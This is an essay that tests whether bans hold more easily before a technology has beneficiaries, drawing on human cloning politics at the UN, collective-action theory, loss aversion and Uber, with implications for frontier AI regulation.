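# Whether technologies are easier to ban before anyone depends on them: cloning, sterile seeds and frontier AI

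## What does it mean to restrict a technology before anyone depends on it?

Human reproductive cloning is the creation of a child who is genetically almost identical to an existing person. It began to look possible in February 1997, when news broke that researchers in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Governments responded by banning the procedure before anyone had tried it on humans. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46 countries that have formally banned human cloning. Nobody has confirmed a cloned birth, and Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* describes the occasional claims of success as all unfounded.

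Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the training of their successors) is in the opposite position, because more than a billion people already use it while others argue over whether to restrict it.

One explanation for why early bans work is that nobody benefits from the technology yet, so there are no beneficiaries to oppose the ban. This beneficiary explanation is a claim about the main cause of success, so it competes with other explanations, such as that the technology was dangerous, repugnant or not much use to anyone.

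Several writers come close to stating the beneficiary explanation. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), surveys technologies that states and firms delayed or dropped. He lists the lack of any profitable use along the way among the features that seem to have helped, and he thinks AI meets this condition poorly. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that rules which prevent an innovation are much easier than rules which prevent its spread. Its reasons are that once a technology exists, its benefits are clear and the designs and skills for copying it are available. Only the first reason concerns beneficiaries. If a ban fails because everyone knows how to make the technology, that is not evidence that beneficiaries defeated it.

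### Beneficiaries and dependence

An anticipatory restriction is a ban, a moratorium (a suspension that its makers intend to review) or a binding limit that an authority adopts before a technology is in general use. A technology may already have laboratories, prototypes and a few early customers by then, so a restriction can be anticipatory even when somebody already has a stake. The term is narrower than what Maas calls technological restraint, which covers any decision to hold back indefinitely from developing or deploying a technology. His list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of cost and worries about risk, and OGAS, an early Soviet "internet" that a committee cancelled. Neither was an anticipatory restriction, because no rule stopped people from building the technology.

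An incumbent beneficiary already gains from a technology and would lose something under a restriction, while a prospective beneficiary expects to gain from a technology that is not yet in use. Prospective beneficiaries may still have someone to speak for them. In 2002 a bioethics council advising the US president recommended a moratorium on research cloning, the creation of cloned embryos for study or for stem cells, with no pregnancy. PBS (2002) reported that Carl Feldbaum, president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, said the moratorium could be devastating to patients who would have to wait longer for cures. No such cures existed, so the patients were prospective beneficiaries, but an established trade body was already speaking for them.

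A technology has at least four kinds of beneficiaries, and they behave differently. Firms gain revenue only from the value they can capture, so a technology can be worth a great deal to society without any firm having a strong reason to fight for it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the example of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more as a result.

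A product may have many users, each with little at stake. Researchers are few and have invested their careers and skills, but AI Impacts finds that the public and policymakers tend to defer to what they take to be the scientific view, particularly early on. Lorenzi, in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*, reports that 63 science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning while insisting that research cloning stay legal. Hardly any scientist had a stake in reproductive cloning, whereas many had one in research cloning. The academies' position therefore fits the beneficiary explanation, but it fits just as well with an honest judgement that only reproductive cloning was dangerous.

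States are unusual because they also write the rules. A state that gains military or economic strength from a technology can simply decline to restrict it, without having to lobby anyone. But that interest doesn't always prevent restraint. Maas counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

When beneficiaries of any kind are numerous or organised enough to defend a technology politically, they form a constituency. How hard they will fight presumably has something to do with how much they depend on the technology, and dependence is a different thing from use. It turns on what a beneficiary would lose and how easily they could replace it. Suppose a technology is worth $V$ a year to someone, the best substitute is worth $S$ a year, and switching costs $C$ once. Then a ban costs that person

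$$(V - S) \text{ per year, plus } C.$$

The number of people using a technology is a poor measure of dependence on it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening uses it heavily but could go back to a search engine tomorrow. A company that has dismissed its support staff and rebuilt its customer service around the same model would have to hire and train people before it could work normally without it.

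Stem-cell research shows how much a substitute can change the calculation. Scientists had wanted cloned embryos as a source of cells that matched a patient's own. From 2006 they learned to make very similar cells from ordinary skin cells. Greely (2020) explains in *Human reproductive cloning* that this method was far simpler and needed neither eggs nor embryos. For many purposes, it brought $S$ close to $V$.

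Entrenchment is the same process in reverse. People invest in the technology, form habits around it and build other technologies that depend on it, so $C$ rises, and alternatives that nobody maintains get worse.

### What counts as success

People who say that the bans on cloning "worked" could mean that authorities adopted them, that they stayed in force, that the banned cloning did not happen, or that the bans prevented it. The first three can all be true even if the fourth is false.

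Adoption is the easiest to check, but it comes in degrees. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes the declaration as ambiguous and non-binding. A country that votes for such a declaration makes a weaker commitment than one that makes cloning a crime.

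A ban can last for decades without opposition, because nobody will make the effort to repeal it if nobody wants to do what it forbids. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it could withstand opposition.

Greely, a law professor at Stanford, wrote in 2020 that scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, but that he knew of nobody who had made a cloned baby or apparently even tried. He did not attribute this to the law. Many countries had never banned reproductive cloning, so a determined cloner could have gone to one of them. The laws had also hardly changed in two decades, while a flurry of announcements by people planning to clone a human had come and gone. Greely called the absence of any attempt "a real mystery" and asked readers for explanations.

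People may even avoid a technology because they wrongly believe it is banned. Maas mentions that people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a widespread but false belief that Parliament had outlawed them. He also warns that real restraint can go unrecorded, because when a state gives up a promising weapon out of concern about its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked.

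The causal question is a comparison between two probabilities. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of protest movements, measures the influence of protests as the chance of an outcome with them minus its chance without them. The same can be done for a rule:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{no practice} \mid \text{rule}) - P(\text{no practice} \mid \text{no rule}).$$

An earlier version of the study set the first probability at 100 per cent because the outcome had happened. A reader objected that an event can happen without having been certain, so the method overstated the influence of protest. The author agreed and revised the estimates, for example to 30 to 50 percentage points for the protests behind Europe's de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops. The revised figures rest on a few hours' research per case and are best read as informed guesses. The difference between the two probabilities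 is still the right measure. If there was a 90 per cent chance that nobody would clone a human by 2020 without any laws, and a 95 per cent chance with them (both figures are invented), the laws contributed five percentage points, though observers saw only that nobody had been cloned.

If a technology has no current or prospective beneficiaries, a ban is easy to pass but changes little, because hardly anyone would have pursued the technology anyway. This is a problem for the explanation that early bans are easier because nobody benefits from the technology yet. The interesting cases are those where somebody badly wanted the technology but did not yet have it.

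### The dilemma of control

The standard source for the idea that technologies are easier to control early is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy. He described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation* gives the example of the car. In 1910 nobody knew what internal combustion engines would do to the climate, and now that everybody knows, a vast number of people rely on them.

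The beneficiary explanation is a political reading of the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. It is narrower than entrenchment, because it leaves out the ways technologies come to depend on one another. Liebert and Schmidt stress this dependence in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). It would make removing a technology expensive even if no one lobbied to keep it.

If nobody knows enough at the start to justify control, as the early half of the dilemma holds, it is unclear how any anticipatory ban got through. For cloning, part of the answer is that people did know something. Dolly followed some 250 failed attempts, and Langlois notes that supporters and opponents of human cloning mostly agreed that the health risks to mother and child made it unethical to try for the time being. Others objected to the idea of a cloned child as such, which required no forecast. *Social Control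 of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues more generally that the tension between knowledge and control is more severe for some technologies than for others. A ban may therefore succeed early because the harm is unusually easy to see, which would be a rival to the beneficiary explanation.

Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which matters a good deal for frontier AI. Today's models are late by any standard. Their successors are early in the sense that nobody has built them, but the firms that would build them and the customers who would buy them are already in place. A restriction could apply only to the successors. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on advanced AI research would not even need to take away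 modern chatbots.

Collingridge argued that society should respond to the dilemma by making mistakes easy to correct, rather than by seeking better forecasts. He took this view because he followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. He rejected what he called the justificationist view, on which a decision is rational only if one can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling complain that the many scholars who cite his dilemma seldom discuss his answer to it.

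He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy once the decision turns out to be wrong, so a lower control cost is better. Where nobody can tell the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is wasted if they fail. He favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly. On this view, many small units are better than a few large ones. The warning signs are long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and system-built tower blocks.

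He described one way dependence arises, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build supply to match. Consumers adjust to the larger supply, demand grows, and the forecast looks correct. The planners have in effect created the beneficiaries whose needs they claimed to be predicting.

For restrictions, the advice seems to favour acting early but provisionally. If a moratorium on an unused technology proves mistaken, a government can lift it, and the main loss is delay. Undoing twenty years of entrenchment is much harder. But a restriction can also have lasting effects that lifting it does not undo. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of nuclear plants companies built, which slowed the learning that would have made later plants cheaper.

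Critics have found other weaknesses. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that anyone who took his criteria seriously might never develop a new technology. Genus and Stirling think his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems that call for fast and sweeping change, such as climate change. Small steps also help only if the first mistake is survivable. The risk from most past technologies grew with the number of units in operation, but AI Impacts raises the possibility that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, in which case trial and error would not help.

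Collingridge wanted disparate interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto, but he never said how to work out in advance who counts as affected. The people who would lose from a restriction usually speak up once a technology is in use, but before then some of them do not know that they would have been its customers or patients.

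## Why would people who already benefit make a restriction harder?

People who know they would lose something from a ban do not always oppose it. Some groups with a great deal to lose stay quiet, while others with less to lose get their way. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have each tried to account for this, but only some of their theories explain why it should matter that the technology already exists.

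### Small groups and large groups

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it, even when they agree on what it is. Suppose that a ban would cost each of a million users $20, and that a $1m campaign would stop it. Together the users would lose $20m, so the campaign would be worth paying for. But no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and a user who gives nothing still keeps the product if the others pay, so each user leaves it to the others. If the product's only manufacturer would also lose $20m, it can pay for the whole campaign and still be $19m better off than under the ban.

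Olson concluded that large groups do not act in their common interest unless someone compels the members to contribute, or gives contributors something that other people do not get. The American Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, grew by giving members first call on the county agent, a publicly funded adviser on farming methods, while other farmers had last call or none. Most industries need no such reward to organise, because they contain few firms. Olson cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. American consumers and taxpayers were among the country's largest groups and had almost no organisation.

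He also saw limits to the power of small groups. An industry does best on narrow matters such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where it is usually the only organised force. On questions that divide the whole country, it faces organised labour and other large lobbies. Business as a whole is a large group that is hard to organise, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of welfare legislation.

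The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of group size*, objects to Olson's argument because large groups also have more resources and more potential contributors. Women and African Americans have produced much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have. A demonstration needs a minimum number of people, which a large university is more likely to supply than a small one. Even if Olson is right about the typical member of a large group, he may be wrong about the group as a whole, since a campaign may need only a small minority who care a great deal.

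Olson's theory concerns the size of groups, so it applies equally to a few firms that only hope to profit from a technology. The biotechnology trade body that spoke up for research cloning, for example, was defending cures that did not exist. A launch mostly adds practical advantages, such as a list of customers and revenue to spend on lobbying. It also gives the firm time to organize, and collective action usually takes quite some time to develop, according to the Palgrave Dictionary of Economics.

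### Where the costs and benefits of a ban fall

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policy changes by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or dispersed among many (Gustavsson, 1980, *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*). This gives four combinations, which are named in Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. The last column of the table below applies them to bans on technology.

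| Costs | Benefits | Type of politics | A ban of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | One industry loses its product and a rival industry gains |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Entrepreneurial | A firm loses its product and everyone is slightly safer |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Client | Future users miss out and an older industry gains |
| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian | Future users miss out and everyone is slightly safer |

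Once a technology is on sale, banning it hurts an identifiable firm as well as scattered users. Supporters of a ban must then rouse a public that gains little per person against an opponent that is already organised. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the usual situation, because the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and shared. But it also finds that supporters of environmental controls often lose the first round or two and win later, as the harm grows and methods of control improve. People who already benefit from a technology may therefore delay restrictions more often than they defeat them.

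Client politics complicates the beneficiary explanation. If an older industry wants a new technology banned before launch, the ban has a powerful sponsor and no organised opponent. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how established trades obtain this kind of protection. In Utah, a woman who wanted to braid hair for money faced nearly two years of school and $16,000 in tuition, and hardly any voters keep track of such rules. An early ban might likewise succeed because the makers of a competing product wanted it, rather than because nobody yet benefited from the new technology.

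Wilson's evidence is suggestive at best. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students into government agencies to test theories he thought misguided, chiefly that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate. DeLong's review, *Models of Regulation*, found the resulting book's overall approach diffuse. Nine authors writing about nine regulatory programmes can illustrate the four types of politics, but can hardly establish how often each occurs.

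### Gains and losses

Neither Olson nor Wilson explains why the same person would fight harder to keep something than to get it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They consider the difference far too large to be explained by income effects.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave coffee mugs to half of their participants and then let people trade. Because the mugs were assigned at random, owners and non-owners should have valued them about equally on average. Research Live's *New frontiers* reports that among students at Cornell University, whose shop sold the mug for $6, owners wanted at least $5.25 on average, while the others would pay only $2.25 to $2.75. The gap persisted even when participants could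 learn from the market. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who had bought wine at $10 a bottle. When the price reached $200, he would neither sell a bottle nor buy another.

If bans work in the same way, someone who never gets a $100 product forgoes a gain of $100, while someone who has to give it up suffers a loss that feels more like $200. Loss aversion therefore makes the timing of a ban matter in itself, which Olson's theory does not. Tversky and Kahneman also report that people tend to gamble when choosing between a sure loss and a substantial chance of a larger one. Users of a dangerous technology may face that choice, because they would certainly lose something under a ban, while the danger may never materialise.

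Not everyone accepts the experiments as evidence of loss aversion. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, attribute the reluctance to trade to the experimenters' procedures and question legal arguments that rely on it. However, Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, notes that prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, is widely regarded as the best available description of how people evaluate risk in experiments. Even if people value a mug they own twice as highly, they may not take political action against a ban, such as writing to their representative.

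### Growing too big to ban

Some firms set out to win customers who will oppose restrictions. Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, which entered cities that limited the number of taxis and often fixed their fares. Uber sometimes subsidised rides, as when it cut fares by 25 per cent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to drivers. They quote *Wired* magazine, which called this "cultivating constituents", meaning people who would complain if someone in power tried to take their Uber away.

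In 2015 the mayor of New York, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote to him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone.

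By Olson's argument, most of these riders should have done nothing, since no single email could save Uber. But in a footnote on voting, Olson allowed that people ignore burdens below a certain threshold, so someone who would never give money to a political party may still vote for it or sign a petition. Uber's app let riders protest with a few taps, and the company paid for the organising. Barry and Pollman point out that politicians have usually built coalitions from organised groups, whereas firms like Uber mobilise people whom nobody has organised. The firm has the money and motive that Olson expected of a small group, and its users provide the votes.

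Mobilising users does not always work. Barry and Pollman say that Uber won in New York "at least for the time being" and lost some battles elsewhere. They doubt that a firm can mobilise users who do not much like it, or who play its games too casually to care. Money alone is not enough either. A group in Ohio spent over $20m on a ballot measure that would have legalised marijuana and given its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, but the measure failed. Collier, Dubal and Carter find in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that the politics of Uber in the United States does not fit existing models of regulation, so Uber may be a poor guide to what other firms can do.

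*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) describes lawbreaking by such firms more favourably, as an overlooked opportunity for democratic feedback. New York had added only about 1,000 taxi licences in 75 years, and Uber put almost 12,000 new cars on the city's streets in four years. Uber's riders had used the service, so they could tell the city what they would lose under a cap. If officials ban a technology early, nobody can give them this information.

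### A worked example

Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it works, it will earn a firm $100m, give users benefits worth $200m and do $150m of harm to other people. Suppose also that the government will ban the technology if the harm exceeds what the ban's organised opponents stand to lose.

Before launch, the expected harm is 10 per cent of $150m, or $15m, and the firm's expected stake is $10m. Future users stand to gain an expected $20m, but they do not yet know they will be users, so they take no part. The ban passes because the expected harm exceeds the firm's stake, even though the total expected benefits of $30m are twice the harm. After launch, the firm and its users together have $300m at stake, against $150m of harm, so the ban fails, as it should.

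Now raise the harm to $400m. A ban after launch would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $400m of harm at a cost of $300m. But if users count their losses double, the opposition is

$$100 + 2 \times 200 = 500,$$

which is enough to block it. Before launch the same ban would have passed by 40 to 10.

| Case ($m) | Harm | Organised opposition | Total benefits | Ban passes? | Ban worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
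| Before launch, lower harm | 15 | 10 | 30 | Yes | No |
| After launch, lower harm | 150 | 300 | 300 | No | No |
| Before launch, higher harm | 40 | 10 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| After launch, higher harm, losses doubled | 400 | 500 | 300 | No | Yes |

A ban is easier to pass when nobody benefits from the technology yet, whether the ban is good or bad. The lack of opposition to a ban is therefore no evidence that it was a good idea.

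The early ban passes because the technology has no users yet to oppose it. The low chance of success doesn't explain why it passes, since that reduces the expected harm and the expected benefits in the same proportion. Uncertainty would matter if lobbying had a fixed cost, because a firm will spend $12m to protect $100m but not to protect an expected $10m.

The outcome in the last row depends on how heavily users weigh their losses. If users multiply their losses by $\lambda$, the opposition is $100 + 200\lambda$, and it blocks the worthwhile ban whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.5. If Plott and Zeiler are right and ownership makes little difference, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the ban passes. Calling the ban worthwhile also involves an ethical judgment, because the table values the technology at what it was worth to users as a gain. Someone who counts the extra pain of losing it as a real cost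 would put the cost of the ban at $500m, and the ban would then not be worthwhile.

The example favors supporters of a ban because it assumes that potential victims press their case in full. Olson's argument applies to them as much as to users. If their lobbying before launch reflects only half of the lower harm figure, it amounts to $7.5m against the firm's $10m, and the firm defeats the ban without any help from users. Even an early ban therefore needs someone to represent the people it would protect.

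### Rival explanations

If the beneficiary explanation is right, a ban should weaken once people gain from the technology, even if nothing else changes. Governments should also find it hard to ban technologies that already have organised users. Four other explanations lead to different predictions.

People may support a ban because they find the technology morally repugnant. The ban should then hold even after the technology becomes safe and profitable, and weaken only when attitudes change. If two technologies have equally few beneficiaries, the more repugnant one should be easier to ban. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, public aversion is one of the features that appear to have helped past restraint. Aversion is hard to separate from a lack of beneficiaries, because firms and researchers avoid work that would disgrace them. The technology then lacks beneficiaries, as the beneficiary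 explanation requires, but only because people find it repugnant.

A technology may also go unused because it doesn't work or because few people want what it does. If so, we would expect little use even in countries that never banned it, and more interest once it performs better, regardless of the law at the time.

Whether a substitute exists may matter more than whether anyone already benefits from the technology. The two explanations differ most when a technology is already in wide use. If substitutes matter more, a good enough one should make it possible to ban something that firms and users depend on, and the ban should come soon after the substitute arrives. Without a substitute, even a technology that nobody uses yet should attract determined advocates.

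The last possibility is that bans work when only a few actors can build the technology, because a government can watch them all. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the safety record of nuclear power partly to the small number of plants and the technical competence of their operators, which make monitoring easier. If this explanation is right, bans should hold even against people with large stakes in the technology, and should fail once skills and equipment spread, whether or not anyone gains much.

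On Olson's theory, a ban faces its strongest opposition when it affects only a few firms. But a few firms are also the easiest to inspect, so their small number may help them block a ban and yet help the government enforce one that passes.

### Judging technologies that nobody built

A technology may have no beneficiaries simply because nobody wants it, which creates a selection problem when comparing early bans with late ones. Suppose governments ban 20 unused technologies. Ten are worthless, so nobody pursues them and those bans hold. People want the other ten, and five of those bans hold. In total, 15 of the 20 bans hold, or 75 per cent, but the rate is only 50 per cent for technologies that people want. If late bans also hold half the time, early bans look more successful only because the total includes worthless technologies.

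AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) offers one way round this. It collects only cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes worthless technologies, and the project also aims to record how much value people gave up. Because it leaves out the cases in which people gave in to temptation, it can show that restraint is possible and what brought it about, but not how often restraint succeeds.

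Screening can also go too far because, as Maas describes, people tend to assume that an abandoned weapon would never have worked. He adds in Verfassungsblog that people remember new weapons and failures of arms control much better than weapons that nobody built. His examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but never built.

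Maas accepts that governments sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and at other times because of political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

A technology can also look useless because people gave it up. Maas notes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. They soon lost it because, by his account, buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. An engineer who dismissed electric cars in 1960 would have been judging a technology that had missed decades of investment.

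Researchers will overestimate the effect of bans if they ignore that some technologies were abandoned because they were worthless, and underestimate it if they assume all of them were. The best way to avoid both mistakes is to check what engineers expected the technology to do and how much firms and states had spent on it before the decision, and whether anyone protested when the restriction came.

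## Did bans on human reproductive cloning hold because nobody depended on it?

To clone an adult animal, a researcher removes the nucleus, which contains the DNA, from an unfertilised egg. The researcher then replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell, usually by fusing the cell and the egg with a jolt of electricity. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes an embryo that carries the DNA of the animal that supplied the body cell.

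Reproductive and research cloning both begin with the same procedure, somatic cell nuclear transfer. IAP (2003), a worldwide network of science academies, explains that they differ only after five or six days, when the embryo has about 100 cells. To make a child, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus. To do research, a scientist takes the embryo apart and grows stem cells from it.

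Cloning is a useful test of the idea that a technology is hard to ban because people benefit from it. Research cloning and reproductive cloning use the same eggs, equipment and early steps, but many scientists and patients wanted research cloning, while hardly anyone wanted reproductive cloning. If the idea is right, research cloning should have been much harder to ban than reproductive cloning.

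### From Dolly to national bans

The day after the news about Dolly broke, President Clinton gave a bioethics commission ninety days to report on cloning. The philosopher Steinbock (2006) recounts in *Reproductive Cloning* that the commission's members could agree only that the technique was unsafe. They recommended continuing a moratorium on federal funding and left the moral questions for later.

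Other governments went further. According to *Variations and voids*, which tabulates national cloning laws, Denmark prohibited both kinds of human cloning in 1997, and Austria had implicitly done so in 1992, before Dolly was born. In 1998 the Council of Europe added to its bioethics convention a protocol against creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being, whether living or dead", as the Center for Genetics and Society quotes it.

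Most legislatures passed no ban on reproductive cloning. In 2004 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, cited a UNESCO count of 21 countries that explicitly prohibited it and eight more that interpreted their existing laws as prohibiting it. Hardly anyone in the other 160 or so countries stood to lose from a ban, so one would have been easy to pass, but someone still had to push for it and hardly anyone did. Some African delegations at the United Nations thought that cloning was taking up time and money better spent on poverty and AIDS.

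A few people announced that they would clone a human. Greely lists the physicist Richard Seed, who seems to have done nothing, and two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, who claimed to have started pregnancies but never announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who believed that aliens had commanded them to clone people, founded a company, Clonaid. After the US Food and Drug Administration stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia, the company moved to the Bahamas. By 2004 it claimed to have produced 14 cloned children, but it didn't allow anyone independent to test them.

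According to the Center for Genetics and Society, advocates of reproductive cloning hoped to produce a child before a global ban was in place, because they expected opposition to weaken once a cloned child existed. Uber used much the same strategy against taxi regulators, but it had a working service, whereas the would-be cloners had only announcements. Those announcements helped the case for a ban. France and Germany argued that the world needed a treaty partly to stop people who had vowed to clone humans from exploiting gaps in national law.

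### Why there is no treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty to ban only reproductive cloning. Both had banned research cloning at home, but they did not think a treaty covering it could win general agreement. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that they wanted to start with what everyone agreed on and leave research cloning, the harder question, until later.

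The Vatican, which regards embryos as human beings, was the first to propose that the treaty also ban research cloning. By early 2002 the United States was lobbying against the French-German plan. In April 2003 Costa Rica submitted a rival draft that would have banned all human cloning. Even Germany's parliament told its diplomats to change course, because many members thought the narrow treaty would seem to approve of research cloning.

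By the autumn of 2003, countries had split into two camps. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records one draft resolution from 45 countries, including Costa Rica and the United States, and another from 14, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan. Belgium and its allies now wanted the treaty to explicitly affirm research cloning. On 6 November Iran, acting for the Islamic states, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79.

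Protecting those who benefited from research cloning was only one motive behind that vote. Britain and Singapore voted to protect their scientists. France and Germany, which had no such scientists to protect, voted the same way because they thought such divided negotiations would achieve nothing. Most Islamic states had not yet formed a policy on cloning and wanted more time.

Diplomats then gave up on a treaty and negotiated a non-binding declaration, which the General Assembly adopted on a divided vote in March 2005. It asks governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning, but only "inasmuch as" cloning conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government could read this as a call to ban all human cloning or only the kinds it already opposed. One diplomat told McCook that the text was intentionally ambiguous (*UN bans reproductive cloning*).

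None of the delegates who explained their votes defended reproductive cloning. In the United Nations record of the debate, Singapore's representative said there was still unanimity that it should be banned, and complained that others had hijacked the original initiative. No government opposed that ban, but the treaty failed because countries that objected to research cloning would not accept one that didn't also ban it. The treaty would probably have succeeded if nobody had wanted research cloning or nobody had objected to it.

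### The defenders of research cloning

Research cloning had support that reproductive cloning lacked. The Center for Public Integrity found that patient groups such as the Parkinson's Action Network campaigned for it, as did a global coalition of scientists backed by some 50 Nobel laureates. One Western European diplomat said scientists had never been so involved in an issue at the UN.

Several states also had a financial stake in the field. Britain had nearly 400 biotechnology companies with 19,000 workers, and had just opened a £4.6m stem-cell bank. Singapore was building a complex for 2,000 scientists. Britain announced that it would never join a treaty against research cloning, though a British official denied that economic interests had influenced this decision.

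If these interests determined how governments behaved, countries that allowed research cloning should have voted against the declaration, and countries that had banned it should have voted in favour. The table compares some governments' votes with their policies at the time.

| Country | Policy on research cloning | Vote in March 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Allowed under licence | Against |
| Belgium | Allowed | Against |
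| China | Allowed | Against |
| South Africa | Allowed under strict control | Abstained |
| United States | No federal funding, but no federal ban | For |
| Canada | Banned | Against |
| Denmark | Banned | Against |
| France | Banned | Against |
| Norway | Banned | Against |
| Australia | Banned | For |
| Germany | Banned | For |

As the first half of the prediction suggests, governments with a stake in research cloning were likely to resist a ban on it. The United States was a large exception, since it had the world's biggest biotechnology industry but led the campaign for a total ban. Diplomats told the Center for Public Integrity that the Bush administration wanted something to show religious conservatives, which an American official denied. The second half of the prediction fails, because countries that had banned research cloning voted both ways, and some governments resisted for reasons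 unrelated to who stood to benefit from the research. Norway, for example, opposed both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus.

Both camps thought that time favoured research cloning, because they assumed that a technology becomes harder to ban as more people work on it. Supporters of a total ban called for urgent action because, they said, scientists were rushing to begin before the UN could stop them. Heinrich Hahn, a Danish diplomat who opposed a total ban, said that time was on his camp's side because another five years would bring a significant amount of research.

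Later events did not support them. From 2006, scientists could make similar stem cells from skin, so many people who might have come to depend on cloned embryos no longer needed them. This alternative came a year too late to save the treaty, so the UN talks cannot show whether opposition to a total ban would have faded once scientists had it.

Research cloning also had no patients who depended on it. The President's Council on Bioethics, as Steinbock quotes it, pointed out that its beneficiaries were "hypothetical and in the future". Some of the evidence that it could work was also false. In 2004 Hwang Woo Suk, a South Korean scientist with government funding, claimed to have taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo. South Korea voted against the declaration in March 2005, saying that research cloning would relieve pain and suffering. That December, investigators found that Hwang's work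 was fraudulent. Greely dates the first genuine stem-cell lines from cloned human embryos to 2013.

Even when nobody yet gains from a technology, it is not easy to ban if organised groups expect to gain from it. These groups are especially effective at resisting a ban when they already have jobs, funding and institutions in a related field, as stem-cell scientists did.

The clearest evidence for the explanation comes from Australia, which banned both research and reproductive cloning in 2002 and voted for the UN declaration in 2005. Its parliament reopened the law in 2006. The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws* reports that Australia began to allow research cloning under licence, for up to fourteen days of embryo growth, but kept the ban on reproductive cloning. Scientists had wanted the research ban relaxed, while nobody was fighting the reproductive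 ban. But parliament had another reason to treat them differently, since reproductive cloning could injure a child.

### Beneficiaries who wanted a ban

Several groups that might have been expected to oppose a ban on reproductive cloning supported one. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented more than 1,000 firms, supported a legally enforceable ban in 2002. So did the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the United States. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine opposed any attempt at reproductive cloning, although its members run the kind of clinic that would have sold the service. The Parkinson's Action Network and other patient groups also backed a ban.

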